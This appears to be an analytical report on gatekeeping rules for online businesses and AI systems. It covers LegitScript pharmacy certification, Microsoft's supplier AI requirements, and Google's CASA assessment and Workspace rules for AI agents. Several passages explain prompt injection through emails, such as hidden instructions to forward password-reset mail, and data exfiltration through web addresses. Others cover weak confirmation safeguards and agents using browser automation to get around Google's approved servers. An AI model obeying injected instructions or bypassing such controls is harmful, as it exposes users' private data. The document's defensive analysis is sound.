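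LegitScript asked the Supreme Court to settle the conflict between the two courts, but the justices refused on October 6, 2025, according to Law360's *LegitScript LLC, Petitioner v. PharmacyChecker.com LLC*. PharmacyChecker.com has therefore lost its antitrust claim in New York but kept it in Oregon, with the same evidence about its business.

PharmacyChecker's case depends on showing that the alleged boycott reduced its visitors from Google and Bing. When Google retired an old version of its traffic-measuring tool, a PharmacyChecker employee saved the overall figures but lost 19 months of data showing which search engine visitors came from. According to Twigger, the judge found this negligent and ordered PharmacyChecker to present its numbers for that period as estimates.

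LegitScript's counterclaims accused PharmacyChecker of racketeering and false advertising because it told Americans on its website that importing medicine was generally safe. Simon found that any harm to LegitScript was too indirect. The Lund Report's *Portland-based Legitscript asks federal judge to reconsider demand for 1.2 million documents* (2026) described the next stage of the dispute that March. More than six years after PharmacyChecker sued, the parties were still arguing over evidence, and no court had decided whether a boycott took place.

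LegitScript faces at least one other antitrust suit. Empower Clinic Services filed it in the same Oregon court in March 2025, according to PacerMonitor (2025), a service that tracks court records.

### Rogue pharmacies and lawful price comparison

The case for LegitScript's certificate starts with the danger of buying medicine online. The Justice Department's account of the Google investigation describes pharmacies selling controlled drugs to people without valid prescriptions. It also says that Canadian regulators have no authority over Canadian pharmacies' shipments to Americans, and that many of these pharmacies sell drugs from countries with weaker rules. A buyer who chooses a Canadian site for its safety may therefore get medicine that no Canadian authority has checked. According to LegitScript's lawyers, roughly one American adult in nine fills prescriptions online.

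LegitScript has classified more than 140,000 pharmacy websites as operating outside the rules. The figure includes sites that breached any pharmacy regulation, not only those selling fake or harmful drugs, and LegitScript has a commercial interest in it because it sells protection against such sites. There is strong evidence that illegal sales were common and that Google profited from them. There is much less evidence on how many patients were harmed, or how far certification has reduced that harm.

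PharmacyChecker replies that comparing prices is lawful. The site does not buy, sell or dispense drugs, and many of its users around the world can legally use the pharmacies it lists. One pharmacy testified that only about 3.5% of clicks from the site led to a sale. An American who looks up a foreign price may only want to know how much more a local pharmacy charges. PharmacyChecker's *The Lawsuit to Stop the Conspiracy* says the *Journal of the American Medical Association* recognised the site as a valuable resource for finding a reputable online pharmacy.

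Under the current rules, a comparison site that links to foreign pharmacies would have great difficulty advertising, even though it sells nothing itself, because it would fail under both Google's policy and LegitScript's standards. Google says it errs on the side of caution, especially with pages that link to anything that appears to facilitate online sales of medicine. LegitScript's standards forbid a website to facilitate the dispensing of unapproved drugs, and a business that a site promotes can count as the site's affiliate.

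PharmacyChecker is not an entirely neutral information service, however. According to LegitScript's court filings, PharmacyChecker's website told Americans that people "are not prosecuted" for importing medicine for personal use and that the authorities stop less than 1% of orders. PharmacyChecker also charges the pharmacies it accredits, which creates the same conflict of interest as LegitScript's certificate, and LegitScript says it gives the highest bidder the top place in its listings. A rule could still bar the advice on importing drugs and permit the price comparison, but a certificate that a website either has or lacks cannot easily separate the two.

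### Does an AI-run clinic need the certificate?

Google's policy does not mention AI, but it applies to any business that promotes online prescribing, dispensing or sale of prescription drugs, whether the patient talks to a doctor or an AI model. An AI-run telehealth service that leads to a prescription therefore needs the same approvals as an ordinary telemedicine provider. A chatbot that only discusses symptoms probably does not need them, but Google interprets the policy cautiously and could require them if the chatbot ended the conversation with a link to an online pharmacy.

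Such services are likely to add to LegitScript's workload. Applications from telemedicine companies rose by 101% in the year to September 2026. That month MD Integrations and Karpa Health, two companies that help launch telehealth brands, announced partnerships with LegitScript to speed up their clients' certification. If a start-up builds an AI front end on a service like theirs, the service could include help with certification.

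LegitScript's nine standards do not mention AI either, but the one on prescriptions would exclude a fully automated prescriber. It requires that a person with legal authority issue the prescription and forbids prescribing before "the provision of care by a licensed medical professional". If a state changed its law to let an AI system prescribe on its own, the company running it could operate legally there and still fail LegitScript's review.

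An AI system that interviews the patient, suggests a drug and drafts the prescription for a doctor to sign could meet LegitScript's standard. The standard sets no minimum time for the doctor to spend on a case and does not require the doctor to read the conversation. It leaves both matters to local telemedicine law.

Other standards would apply to the AI indirectly. The service would have to protect health information as the law requires, and it could not mislead patients about a treatment's benefits, whether through a chatbot or an advertisement. But the standards don't describe any test of a model's answers, so LegitScript would have to learn about bad advice from other sources, such as the website or a regulator's action. A clinic could keep its certificate until someone complained, even if its model regularly suggested the wrong dose and its doctors signed off without noticing.

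## Microsoft's assurance rule for AI suppliers, and what cloud hosts ask of customers

Microsoft asks its own suppliers much more about their AI than LegitScript asks clinics. A company that sells Microsoft an AI system, or runs one for it, must provide a report or certificate from an outside assessor before Microsoft's staff can give it AI work. The rule applies only to companies that want Microsoft as a customer.

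### How a supplier turns Green

The rule is part of Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme (SSPA), which its purchasing department runs with its lawyers, security staff and Office of Responsible AI. According to Microsoft's *SSPA* page, the programme covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or use AI systems, in their work for the company.

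A supplier first fills in a profile stating what data it will handle and where, whether it uses subcontractors, whether it processes card payments for Microsoft and whether it provides AI systems. The answers determine which of Microsoft's 63 Data Protection Requirements (DPR) apply. Microsoft's business groups can hire the supplier only for work that its profile covers, so a company that leaves out AI avoids the AI requirements but cannot be hired for AI work.

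Every supplier then signs a yearly self-attestation that it meets the requirements assigned to it. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) sets a limit of 90 days from the request, and the programme's staff have no authority to extend it. If a supplier misses the deadline, its status changes from Green to Red. Microsoft's purchasing tools check this status and won't process new orders for work under the programme until it is Green again. Microsoft may also deactivate the supplier's account in its payment system. New suppliers can't start work until their status is Green.

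AI suppliers must support their own statement that they comply with either an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which concerns how an organisation manages its AI, or an independent assessment against Section K, the part of Microsoft's requirements that deals with AI. The supplier chooses the assessor and pays for the work. Microsoft's *SSPA Preferred Assessors List* also lets suppliers use firms that are not on the list if they meet Microsoft's criteria. An assessor can qualify through an accountancy body, as an ISO auditor or with a certificate from a recognised privacy or security organisation.

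Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) instructs assessors to check that the supplier's self-attestation is accurate, and not to decide which requirements apply. For each requirement, the assessor can only mark the supplier compliant, report a conflict with local law, report a conflict with the supplier's contract, or confirm that the requirement does not apply. The form has no option for failure because the supplier must fix any shortfall before submitting the report. Microsoft therefore receives only passing reports, although it can ask the assessor for the testing documents behind them.

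This arrangement gives suppliers a good reason to fix their faults, but it also creates work for assessors who sell the fixes. Michalsons, a firm that assesses Microsoft suppliers, offers to provide documents that a client lacks and then sign the letter confirming compliance, though the client may get the documents elsewhere. An assessor who has written a client's AI policy has a conflict of interest in judging it.

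Microsoft's own staff also review any claim that a requirement doesn't apply, and the guide names no outside body that could overrule them. In the full text of the requirements, Microsoft (2026) states that they take precedence over a supplier's contract unless the supplier can point to a clause that overrides them. A large AI developer could try to negotiate such a clause, but a ten-person company probably wouldn't have the bargaining power.

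### Section K, item by item

Section K contains 13 requirements, numbered 51 to 63. They apply to suppliers whose services to Microsoft involve AI systems.

| Item | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| 51 | Sign Microsoft's contract terms for AI. Disclose changes to the system's intended uses promptly and review those uses at least once a year. |
| 52 | Keep any AI system that counts as a "Prohibited Practice" out of its work for Microsoft. |
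| 53 | Have a plan for AI incidents, including how long it takes to switch off a feature or return to an earlier version. Tell Microsoft about data breaches and about failures that affect an intended use. |
| 54 | Keep transparency disclosures about the system and give them to Microsoft on request. |
| 55 | Have signed agreements with its own AI suppliers that cover data handling, confidentiality, intellectual property, liability and incidents. |
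| 56 | Name the people responsible for running the system and managing its risks, including bias and ethical concerns. |
| 57 | Assess risks to privacy, security or responsible use, such as bias and unintended consequences. |
| 58 | Explain how the system reaches decisions. |
| 59 | Monitor the system continuously and adapt it as new risks appear. |
| 60 | Report error types, performance measures and known limits for each intended use, with evidence of accuracy. |
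| 61 | Update its disclosures and tell Microsoft when uses, functions or performance information change. |
| 62 | Document how it monitors the system, reproduces failures, collects feedback and keeps outside components up to date. |
| 63 | Act if the system proves unfit for an intended use, by closing the gap or withdrawing the system, and tell customers. |

Items 58 and 59 call for the same evidence: a log of failures, misuse and hallucinations (false model outputs presented as fact), with proof of what the supplier did about them.

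Item 60 comes closest to a rule about behaviour. The supplier must define acceptable error ranges for each use, including rates of false positives and false negatives. It must document its protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's rules, and against tampering with the model's data. It must also show how it discourages users from trusting the output too much.

For example, a company whose software transcribes Microsoft's support calls must state under item 60 how many errors are acceptable and show how accurate the software is. Microsoft sets no general error limit, so the company proposes its own. Microsoft also does not instruct the assessor to run the software on sample calls. An assessor can therefore confirm that the company has set a limit and produced accuracy figures without learning whether the software transcribes Scottish accents poorly.

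Item 53 is easier to check, because a supplier either has a tested way of returning to an earlier version or it doesn't. Most of Section K can be checked in the same way, since it requires suppliers to keep records, name responsible people and warn Microsoft when something goes wrong. These duties should limit the damage from a bad model, but they give little assurance of a model's quality.

Item 52 is new. The requirements don't define a "Prohibited Practice", but the wording closely follows the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. A supplier outside Europe could therefore be bound by something close to the European ban through its contract with an American company. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a comparison by a firm that carries out these assessments, advises suppliers to meet the item by following the instructions in their agreement with Microsoft and providing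 evidence on request.

### From version 11 to version 12

Section K first appeared in version 10 of the requirements, which took effect in September 2024, according to Schellman's *Microsoft's SSPA Program Update* (2025). That version also required suppliers whose AI fell under "Sensitive Use" to have an ISO 42001 certificate. Microsoft (2024) defined this as AI whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.

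The next version, in April 2025, kept these rules. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v11* (2025) lists seven additions and removals, none in the AI section. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) lists examples of Sensitive Use, including credit scoring, university admissions, medical diagnosis, mental health services and systems that could generate election disinformation. Several of these overlap with high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act.

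Version 12 replaced it in March 2026 and was still current that June. It applies to more companies but asks less of some of them:

| | Version 11 (April 2025) | Version 12 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs outside assurance for AI | Publishers of AI systems | Publishers and deployers |
| Sensitive Use | ISO 42001 compulsory | No separate rule |
| Other AI systems | Assurance covering AI and data protection together | Assurance covering AI, plus any other checks the profile triggers |
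| Who may assess Section K | Preferred assessors only | Any qualified assessor |
| Adversarial testing before deployment | Required | No longer required |
| Disclosure of groups who may get worse service | Required | No longer required |

A publisher develops, owns or controls an AI system, while a deployer installs, integrates or runs one for Microsoft, whoever built it. Under version 11, a contractor that set up another company's chatbot on a Microsoft support line could usually skip the AI requirements. Now the contractor needs its own assessment or certificate. It may also have to get information from the chatbot's developer, since item 58 encourages openness about a model's architecture and training data. Like LegitScript's rule on partners, the change puts pressure on companies that have no contract with the company that sets the rule.

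The rule is less clear for suppliers that only use AI in their work, such as a translation agency that drafts with Microsoft's Copilot. Version 11 expressly exempted suppliers that only used Copilot or other companies' AI. The new guide drops that sentence, but it defines deployers as people who configure, host or run systems, not ordinary users. Sefchick (2026), in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, also counts as deployers anyone who uses another company's AI system to deliver their services. On that reading, the translation agency would need an outside assessment.

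The end of the Sensitive Use rule matters most for the riskiest products. In 2025 a company selling Microsoft a credit-scoring model had to hold an ISO 42001 certificate. In 2026 it can choose a Section K assessment instead, as can a company selling a tool that generates pictures for slides. Section K also no longer refers to sensitive uses or requires the risk assessment to set out controls for them.

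Microsoft gives no reason for these changes in its guide or on its programme page. Schellman describes the changes to Section K mainly as consolidation, which is fair for some items. For example, Microsoft has dropped the separate requirement for a responsible AI programme, but suppliers must still show the programme's documents as evidence for other items.

Consolidation does not explain the loss of *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft (2025) required suppliers to do this and fix the weaknesses before deployment. Version 12 still defines the term, but none of its requirements uses it. Sefchick interprets the removal as a shift from a single testing expectation to wider accountability for how a system operates. But a supplier could monitor its system carefully and still miss an attack that nobody has tried yet. Item 60 still calls for documented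 protections against jailbreaks, so some suppliers will keep testing them, but nothing in Section K now requires such tests before deployment.

Microsoft has also dropped the requirement to name groups who might get worse service, and has not replaced it. Suppliers must still consider bias in general, but they no longer have to tell Microsoft that, for example, a speech tool works less well for older people.

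Microsoft may have dropped the compulsory certificate because a strict rule would have cut it off from products it wanted to buy. ISO 42001 was less than a year old when Microsoft first required it, and few suppliers can have held a certificate. Cost to suppliers may also have been a reason. Schellman had seen suppliers pay for repeat assessments because their first assessor was not on the preferred list, a problem that version 12 removes.

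### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a *management-system standard*, meaning it sets rules for how an organisation runs its processes, not for what its product does. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it writes an AI policy, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, chooses controls to deal with them, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard covers organisations that develop AI and those that only use it.

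Certification bodies separate from ISO issue certificates for its standards. Their auditors examine records and interview staff to find out whether the organisation does what the standard requires. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. The organisation defines which parts of its business it covers, so a buyer needs to read the scope as well as the name on the certificate.

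The standard doesn't set an accuracy level for a medical chatbot or list questions that a model must answer safely. An auditor may ask how the company tests its chatbot, who reviews the results and what happened after the last failure, but doesn't have to put any questions to the chatbot itself. Two companies that had each assessed their risks and followed their own procedures could hold the same certificate even if one company's model made ten times as many mistakes as the other's.

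A certificate of this kind still has some value, because a company can't correct model failures it hasn't recorded, and an auditor is likely to notice missing records. The old Sensitive Use rule therefore guaranteed that the companies selling Microsoft its riskiest AI had been through a thorough audit of their management, but not that an outsider had tested the product.

Microsoft relies on ISO 42001 as a close match for Section K, but Section K specifically requires false positive and false negative rates and protections against jailbreaks. A supplier that submits the certificate must still attest that it meets these requirements, but the certification auditor doesn't assess it against Microsoft's list. The supplier's own declaration may therefore be the only evidence for part of item 60.

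### Cloud customers and marketplace sellers

Microsoft's supplier rule doesn't apply to a company merely because it rents computing power from Microsoft. A firm that runs a diagnostic model for hospitals on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, is a customer and doesn't fill in a supplier profile. If Microsoft hired the same firm to provide the model to Microsoft employees, the firm would need an assessment or an ISO 42001 certificate.

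This limits the rule's power, because an AI company can usually survive without selling to Microsoft. Few can reach the public without a cloud host, and the largest hosts are Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. Section K would therefore regulate far more of the AI industry if Microsoft applied it to Azure's customers.

The cloud hosts rely mostly on their terms of use. A customer promises not to use the service for forbidden purposes, and the host can suspend the account if it finds a breach. Amazon's policy for its AI services also requires customers to add human oversight and testing when they use AI for consequential decisions, such as medical diagnosis or lending. The customer decides what testing is enough, and no assessor has to confirm it.

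Microsoft has gone further with facial recognition. In June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply and describe their intended use before they could use Azure's service for identifying people by their faces. This is a platform review because Microsoft's own staff decide on the applications. They examine the proposed use but not the customer's finished product.

The three companies also run marketplaces where businesses buy software to use with their cloud accounts. Microsoft reviews new listings itself, though it calls the process "certification". Amazon scans the software packages that sellers submit for known security flaws, and Google reviews products before listing them. None of the three appears to require an outside certificate of how a seller's AI model behaves. A seller that fails one of these checks loses a convenient route to business customers but can still sell through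 its own website, so a marketplace is a weaker chokepoint than hosting.

The cloud companies seek ISO 42001 certificates for themselves to reassure their customers. AWS obtained one in November 2024 for services including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate covers Amazon's management of those services, not the applications that customers build with them.

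### The American plan to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud hosts to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The government wanted to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names and to learn who was building powerful models on them. The hosts would not have certified that the models were safe.

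Donald Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, in the last days of his first term. Joe Biden added the reports on AI training in an executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The department does not appear to have issued a final version since. The 2021 order survived, so the government could still bring back the identity checks under it.

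## Google's security assessment and its new rules for AI agents

A company whose AI reads people's Gmail usually needs an outside assessment, called CASA, of how well its app protects the mail it handles. A company that rents Microsoft's servers for its AI needs no such assessment. In November 2026 Google added rules specifically for AI. From February 1, 2027, AI agents must reach Gmail, Drive and Google's other office services through servers that Google runs. The new rules let Google limit directly what an agent can do, instead of relying on an outside firm's judgement as CASA does.

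### Which permissions lead to an assessment

An app enters a Google account through OAuth, a sign-in system that lets a user grant access without giving away a password. The user sees a list of permissions and agrees to them. Google calls these permissions "scopes" and sorts them into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted. Among its office services, Google restricts these:

| Service | Restricted permissions |
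|---|---|
| Gmail | Reading, creating or changing messages, attachments or headers; controlling mailbox access, forwarding or administrator settings |
| Drive | Reading or managing files that the user has not picked one by one |
| Chat | Reading or managing messages |
| Meet | Processing live audio and video from a meeting |

A tool that opens only the Drive files a user picks needs no restricted permission, but an assistant that answers questions about everything in someone's Drive needs one. Gmail's rules are stricter, because even an app that reads only message headers needs a restricted permission.

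Google says the rule about handling restricted data on a server also covers apps that are merely able to do so. A program that downloads mail to a laptop and summarises it with a model on the same laptop would not need the assessment, but it would if it sent each message to a larger model in a data centre. Google is not entirely consistent about this, since in its policy for Workspace developers it writes only that it "may" require an assessor's letter, depending on the service and the number of users.

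The exemptions depend on who uses the app. For personal use, the app must have only a few users, all known personally to the developer, and the users click past a warning that Google hasn't verified it. For testing, the developer lists the permitted accounts by hand. For internal use, the organisation must own the project and limit it to its own staff. A one-person app with 150 strangers as users needs an assessment, while a company's own agent for 5,000 employees does not. These exemptions make sense if the aim is to protect people who can't judge the developer for themselves, and if employers can be expected to look after their own systems. They do little for people who write to the employees, though the agent reads their messages too.

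### How the assessment works

Google's own review comes first. The developer proves ownership of the app's website, publishes a privacy policy, explains why narrower permissions would not be enough, and posts an unlisted YouTube video showing a user granting the permissions and the app using each one. Google warns that the process can take several weeks.

The assessor then checks the app against the CASA requirements. Google puts each project in a tier according to its number of users, the permissions it uses and other features of the app. Broadly, the lower tiers rely on automated scans and the developer's answers to a questionnaire, while at tier 3 the assessor tests the app more thoroughly. An app can move up a tier from one year to the next. Once it has passed at tier 3, it stays there even if it loses most of its users.

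A tool called the CASA accelerator cuts the number of checks for developers who already hold other security certificates. This mostly helps established companies, because a new developer is unlikely to have any.

Renewal is due a year after the date on the assessor's letter, but adding another restricted permission can trigger a new assessment sooner. An AI assistant that starts with access to Gmail and later adds Drive may therefore need a new assessment before the year is up.

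### From $15,000 to $675

The requirement was far more expensive at first. Wen (2018) announced it for Google that October in *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*, and it applied to apps that read or manage consumer Gmail accounts. The assessment included penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system, and a review of the developer's plans for handling a break-in. Wen told developers to expect a fee of $15,000 to $75,000 or more, owed whether or not the app passed.

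Existing apps had until the end of 2019 to complete the assessment, but their developers had to apply for Google's own review by February 15, 2019. If they didn't, Google could block new users a week later and cut off existing ones after March 31. Some services gave up their access instead. In March 2019, IFTTT, which lets people link apps together, removed the functions that read its users' Gmail.

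CASA later brought the price down, partly because its standard requirements suit automated testing. For a time, developers in the lower tiers could avoid paying by scanning their own software with free tools and submitting the results. That option ended in 2024, and developers must now pay an authorised assessor. The $675 that Temple expected to pay for each add-on is near the cheap end of the market, and developers of larger apps pay more.

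The difference matters most to small apps, because the fee doesn't shrink with the number of customers:

| Users | Yearly cost per user at $675 | At $15,000 | At $75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6.75 | $150 | $750 |
| 500 | $1.35 | $30 | $150 |
| 10,000 | $0.07 | $1.50 | $7.50 |

An app with 500 users who each pay $5 a month earns $30,000 a year. The assessment takes about 2% of that at $675 and half at $15,000. Many small apps are free for most users, though. If only 25 of the 500 pay, the assessment costs $27 a year per paying customer at the lower price and $600 at the higher one. Wen argued that the assessment had a wider use, because a developer could show the assessor's letter to business customers. That helps a company selling to businesses far more than one selling a $5 inbox cleaner to the public.

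Even at today's lower prices, developers complain of delay. One developer never received the emailed instructions for the assessment, possibly because of an outdated contact address. Google advises developers to keep their addresses current because its reviewers contact them by email, and it tells them not to start the assessment until the review team does so. A lost email can therefore block a launch just as a failed test can, and paying an assessor more would not solve the problem.

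### What an app may do with the mail

An approved app must also follow data rules that Google calls "Limited Use". Google approves only certain kinds of apps for access to Gmail: email programs, automatic backup tools, tools that help people use email more productively, and services that report on the contents of emails for the user's benefit, such as parcel tracking. It gives AI summaries as an example of a productivity tool.

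Within those purposes, the app can use the data only for features that are prominent to the user. The developer can't sell the data, use it for advertising or use it to judge whether someone qualifies for a loan. Its staff can't read messages except in a few cases, such as when the user agrees to let them see a particular message or when they are investigating abuse.

Google also forbids developers to use the data to create, train or improve an AI model, except a personalised model for the user it came from. An assistant could learn Ana's writing style from her sent mail and use it to draft her replies, but its developer couldn't use her mail to train a model that drafts everyone's replies.

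CASA gives little assurance that developers obey this, because it covers data security and deletion, not how developers use the data. For the training ban, Google relies mainly on a statement of compliance with Limited Use, which each developer must publish in its app or on its website. A developer that secretly trained a model on its users' mail could probably pass the assessment every year until an employee or a leak exposed it.

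Google also requires developers to protect their apps against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. Email makes this easy because anyone can write to an inbox. A message could contain instructions for an AI assistant to find the user's password-reset emails and forward them to the attacker. Google accepts its own product, Model Armor, or any other protection. It sets no minimum standard for how well the protection must work, so a weak filter may satisfy the rule.

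If someone gains unauthorized access, the developer must tell Google promptly, and before making any public statement. This may help Google protect other users quickly, but it also means Google learns of the breach before the developer's customers do.

### The rule that sends agents through Google's servers

On November 24, 2026, Google published the Workspace AI Tools Addendum, which adds terms to the contract that developers accept when they connect to its services. Workspace, which includes Gmail, Drive, Docs, Calendar and Google's other office services, has 4 billion users and 13 million organisations, according to *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* by two Google executives, Thota and Calder (2026).

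Until now, agents could use REST APIs, the same interfaces other programs use. A program requests a message or a file, and Google sends it back for the program to process in any way. Agents must now use servers based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Each server offers a fixed list of tools, such as searching mail or creating a draft, and an agent can use only those.

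Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) also introduces a command-line program for agents that run on a developer's own machine. *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (gabrielanhaia, 2026) treats the program as an approved alternative to the servers.

The rule covers far more than independent agents. It applies to a tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent", an "AI Harness" or any service that uses an AI model, according to Smith's *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (2026). A harness is the layer that launches agents or organises their tasks, according to TrustList's *Google Workspace will make AI agents use its MCP servers*. Smith thinks the wording could cover a hobbyist's script that feeds an inbox to a language model, a case that Google has not addressed directly.

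Software without AI, such as a nightly backup, a fixed script or a program that copies contacts into a sales database, can keep using the REST APIs. The rule is less clear for an ordinary email program with one AI button for summaries. The program isn't obviously "driven by" AI, but the button uses a model to process Workspace data, and TrustList reads the clause as covering any assistant that does so. The developer might be able to register the button separately and send only its requests through Google's server. If not, adding a small AI feature could force the developer to rebuild the entire program.

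### Memory, training and rival products

According to TrustList, the Addendum bars tools from seven practices, and several of these bans limit what an assistant can remember. A tool may process Workspace data only for active tasks that the user has authorised, and must delete the data when the user disconnects the tool. TrustList also describes a flat 30-day limit on storing what Google calls "Google Technical Information", while Smith describes a cap that Google can impose. This information includes profiles of users, charts of who works with whom, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can search it.

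An assistant that answers questions about last year's contracts normally indexes the mailbox once and then adds to the index. Smith points out that under a 30-day limit, it would have to rebuild the index every month. It would have to read the old mail again each time, which would add to the developer's bill if Google charges for the requests.

The 30-day limit also protects people. A profile drawn from ten years of someone's mail can reveal more than any single message, and a thief who broke into the assistant's servers could steal thousands of profiles at once. The limit doesn't prevent such a theft, because current users' profiles would still be on the servers, but it would stop a developer from keeping the profiles of people who no longer use the product.

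The training clause seems stricter than the older Limited Use rule. TrustList reports that the clause bars developers from using Workspace data, or anything derived from it, for training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), evaluation datasets or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If the clause has no exception for personalised models, an assistant that fine-tunes a model on Ana's mail for Ana alone would comply with the older rule but break the newer one.

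The ban on evaluation datasets will please users who worry about privacy, but it may make it harder for developers to find out whether their assistants work. A developer would ideally measure how often its assistant misreads emails by testing it on a large sample of real ones. It will probably have to write artificial emails instead, and these are likely to be tidier than real mail.

Developers also can't use the data to build a product similar to a Workspace service. It isn't clear how this fits with Google's approval of email programs as a use of Gmail data, since every email program resembles Gmail. Google might allow a developer to run a rival email program on the data but not to study the data to improve it. Developers routinely learn from their users, though, so the rule leaves Google much discretion over whom to accuse of breaking it.

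### The checkbox and the penalties

Google relies partly on developers to tell it which apps are agents. Smith reports that a developer registering an app now sees a checkbox for AI-powered use. The Addendum forbids developers to disguise an agent as an ordinary app, but an agent that makes requests at a human pace could be hard to tell from an ordinary email program. The rule will therefore probably work best on companies with a reputation to lose.

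Agents must also have their own registered identity, separate from the developer's other apps, according to TrustList. A company's administrator can then see which activity comes from an agent and which from a person or an ordinary program.

If a developer breaks the rules, Google may restrict or remove its tool's access and suspend its account. According to TrustList, Google may act at once if it reasonably believes that a developer has broken one of the data limits. By contrast, Google gives drug advertisers at least seven days' warning before suspending their accounts. Acting quickly is easier to justify when an agent might be copying mailboxes than when a pharmacy has the wrong paperwork, but a developer suspended by mistake would lose its customers' access before it could explain.

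According to Smith, agents that still use the REST APIs from February 1 will keep working, but only within the standard request limit, even if the developer has paid for a higher one. This is milder than Google's term for the change, "technical enforcement", suggests. A large developer would soon hit the limit, but a small one might notice no difference that day and still be in breach of contract.

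Google will begin billing for its higher usage tier, called Scaled, on April 1, 2027, as Touil (2026) reports in *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. An assistant with a million users who each generate 20 requests a day would therefore cost between $730,000 and $3.65 million a year. Most developers should pay nothing, since Google expected fewer than 1% of active developers to exceed the standard tier when it introduced the tiers in May.

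### Functions that only partners had

When the new servers launched, the Gmail server could search, read and sort mail and create drafts, but most agents couldn't use it to send anything. Smith found that Google's documentation listed tools for sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts as open only to partners, and Google had not said who qualified. Meanwhile, Anthropic was advertising that its assistant, Claude, could send, reply to and forward Gmail messages.

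An independent developer's agent could therefore only leave drafts for the user to send, even if the user had granted it permission to send mail. Until February it could still send through the REST API, but after that doing so would break the terms. It couldn't revise a draft when the user asked for changes, so it had to create another and leave the first one behind.

This lasted only a few days, at least for sending. By November 27 Google had documented seven more operations for the Gmail server, including sending, replying and forwarding (Kowalski 2026, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations*). The timing fits either a gradual release planned all along or a response to complaints.

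Google's Drive server has gaps too. In Smith's comparison, an agent using it could create a report but couldn't move it to another folder, rename it or share it with colleagues. The REST API allows all three, and the new Gmail operations don't fill these gaps. Google's tool list is therefore also a form of regulation, because a developer can comply with every clause of the Addendum and still be unable to offer a feature that Google has not built a tool for.

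### The backlash

Business customers and developers complained that the change could complicate building agents that use business data, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. Fraga (2026), in *Google quer controlar como agentes de IA acessam o Gmail*, published on a Brazilian site that follows Google, reports criticism of the arrangement's costs, restrictions and security.

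Business customers' objections deserve particular attention because the mail in a company's Workspace accounts belongs to the company. A firm that builds an agent for its own staff doesn't need a CASA assessment, but TrustList and Smith mention no similar exemption from the Addendum. If there is none, the firm's agent will have to go through Google's servers to read the firm's mail.

Parekh calls the change a "toll gate" and compares it with similar moves by Amazon, Salesforce and several banks. He sees it as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid when agents do people's work. That may be true for Meta or Anthropic, which can bargain with Google, but a developer with 500 users can only accept the terms or do without Gmail access.

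### Google's security reasons

Google gave its first reasons in May, when its *agent tools and security updates for workspace developers* (2026) mentioned abuse of its interfaces and "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning that an agent might unintentionally copy large amounts of data out of Workspace. According to TrustList, the November announcement added that a valid OAuth token, the digital key an app receives when a user grants it access, used to be reasonable evidence that a person wanted the action, because apps worked at a human pace. An agent with a token can take hundreds of actions that the user never considered.

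Prompt injection is a real problem that CASA was not designed to solve. An assessor can confirm that an app stores its tokens safely, but a prompt injection attack can make the agent misuse its token without anyone stealing it.

Google's main safeguard is that the new servers and the command-line program require a person to confirm before an agent sends email, changes who can see a file or makes bulk edits. Drafting and summarising need no confirmation. If a hidden instruction tells an agent to forward the user's bank statements, the user should see the request and can refuse it. This protection depends on the user reading the request, and someone who approves 40 a day may stop looking closely.

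Confirmation also doesn't cover everything an agent might do with the mail it reads. An agent that can read Gmail and also visit websites could send out a stolen password by putting it in a web address, a step that doesn't involve Gmail. The payment card council's advice to keep private data, untrusted input and outside communication apart addresses this weakness more directly, but Google's servers can enforce that separation only for the tools they control.

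Google also says its servers can help developers get through CASA and Google's other reviews, because confirmations, activity logs and administrator controls are built in. Some small developers may welcome this, since they would have less security software to write and assessors would have less to examine.

The rule could also push developers toward a less safe way of giving agents access to Gmail. Some AI agents can operate a web browser as a person would, clicking through Gmail's ordinary pages without using the REST APIs or Google's new servers. Google may find this activity harder to distinguish from the user's own. Developers who find the approved tools too limited have a reason to try this method, regardless of Google's terms.

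### Google as rule-maker and competitor

Google is regulating products that compete with its own assistant, Gemini, which is built into Workspace and, as Parekh notes, already has inside access. A company choosing between Gemini and an outside assistant will compare what they can remember, what they can do and what they cost, and the Addendum affects all three for the outside assistant.

Some clauses would make sense even if Google had no competing assistant, such as those requiring confirmation before sending, separate identities for agents and activity logs. The retention limit has a plausible privacy purpose, but it also restricts how well an assistant can know the user's past, which is a feature assistants compete on. The clause against similar products is hard to defend on security grounds, because a rival email service doesn't endanger anyone's data merely by being a rival. Restricting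 sending to partners was also hard to defend on security grounds alone. A large company may have better defences, but Google didn't publish a security standard that a small company could meet to qualify.

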